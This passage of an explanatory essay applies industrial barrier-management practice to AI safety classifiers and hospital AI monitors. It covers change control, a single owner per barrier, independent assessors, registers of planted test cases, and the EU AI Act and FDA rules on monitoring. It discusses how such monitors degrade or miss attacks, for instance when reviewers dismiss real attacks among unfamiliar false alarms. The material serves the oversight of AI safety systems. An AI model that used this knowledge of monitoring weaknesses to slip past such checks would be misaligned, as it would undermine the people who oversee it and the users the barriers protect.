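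PSA expects a systematic check of how any modification affects the barrier function and the way equipment, people and tasks fit together. A new classifier may flag different kinds of harmless requests, and reviewers who had learned to recognise the old false alarms may dismiss real attacks among the new ones. The planted test should therefore include the reviewers' decisions. The company should also keep the old version ready to run until the new one has handled several weeks of live traffic.

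### Who decides and who checks

PSA warns that difficulties often arise where the responsibilities of different departments meet. In its example, one discipline "owns" a safety-critical valve, another the instruments and a third the pipeline, and nobody has a view of the whole barrier. The same could easily happen at the chatbot company, where the app team controls which requests reach the classifier, the machine learning team controls the classifier, and the operations team manages the reviewers. In the worked week, the app team caused the fault without changing anything it would have called a safety system. One named person should own the whole barrier and have authority over changes in all three teams.

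Hospitals that buy a model have the added problem that the supplier knows more about it than they do. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, wants buyers to decide how they would notice a failing device and who may switch it off. The purchase contract should cover both. A night nurse who suspects a monitor has stopped working needs to know whom to call and what that person is allowed to do.

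The owner should not be the only assessor, even if the owner is honest. Declaring the barrier impaired costs the owner money and leads to awkward conversations, while an optimistic reading has no consequences for the owner until there is an accident. Owners also tend to test for the failures they already have in mind. Outside assessments found worse results than the owners' own assessments in the covert tests at US airports, the audit of Epic's sepsis model and the review of coverage at OpenAI. None of these comparisons shows that the owner was dishonest, and some of the gaps may come from differences in the definitions used or the patients included.

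Declaring the barrier impaired should be easier than returning it to effective. Anyone on duty in the owner's team should be able to declare it impaired, because a mistake adds a few days of work. Returning it to effective should require the agreement of an assessor who does not report to the owner, because a mistake there leaves users unprotected. The assessor should also hold the register of planted cases and choose some of them. A senior manager responsible for the risk should decide whether to extend the time limit. Øien, Hauge and colleagues (2015) point out in *Towards a holistic approach for barrier management in the petroleum industry* that investigations of major accidents often find weaknesses in several barriers and sometimes reach top managers and the boardroom, so it is better for those managers to see the decision beforehand.

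Few hospitals can afford an independent team for each model. In December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced a contract with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 devices with AI functions. Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data, ECRI will test selected devices in its laboratory, and the results will go into a public online dashboard. Pooling data from many hospitals would make it easier to detect a fault in the model itself. Each hospital would still need its own checks, because a fault in one hospital's data feed would hardly affect the pooled figures.

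### What the law requires

The main EU duties for barrier models do not apply yet. An amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended text, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, gives critical infrastructure as an example of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second. The chatbot company's classifier fits none of the Annex III areas in that summary, so the high-risk rules probably do not cover it.

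Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale under a written plan that is part of the technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027, only three months before the first deadline, to adopt guidance and a template for the plan. The monitoring duty is in Article 72, outside the chapter that the amendment delayed. But that chapter contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

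The definition of a safety component also matters because it is one of the main ways a system can be classified as high-risk. White & Case explain that a system that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. This test is similar to the earlier thought experiment for telling an aid from a barrier element. A company that relies on an "assistant" should be wary of using the exemption.

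Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply come under the act only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A barrier model can lose much of its detection power when the world around it changes, even if its design stays the same. A private hospital's monitor from 2027 could therefore deteriorate for years without coming under the act, though medical device law would still apply. If retraining counts as a significant change, the rule might give a provider a reason to postpone retraining.

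In the United States, FDA has issued final guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), but has not settled its position on monitoring. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan and, once FDA has authorised the plan, make those changes without a new application for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission. The approach suits retraining because the manufacturer has to think about changes before a fault puts it under pressure. A hospital should still test each update on its own patients, since an authorised change can work well on average but badly at a particular hospital.

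FDA published draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device in January 2025 and has not yet finalized it. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, a law firm's commentary, describes an expectation that developers will monitor performance after release for problems such as drift. FDA's own list placed the final guidance among its lower priorities for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with draft advice on generative AI. FDA is still collecting opinions on generative devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asked, among other things, how to monitor them once they are on the market, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.
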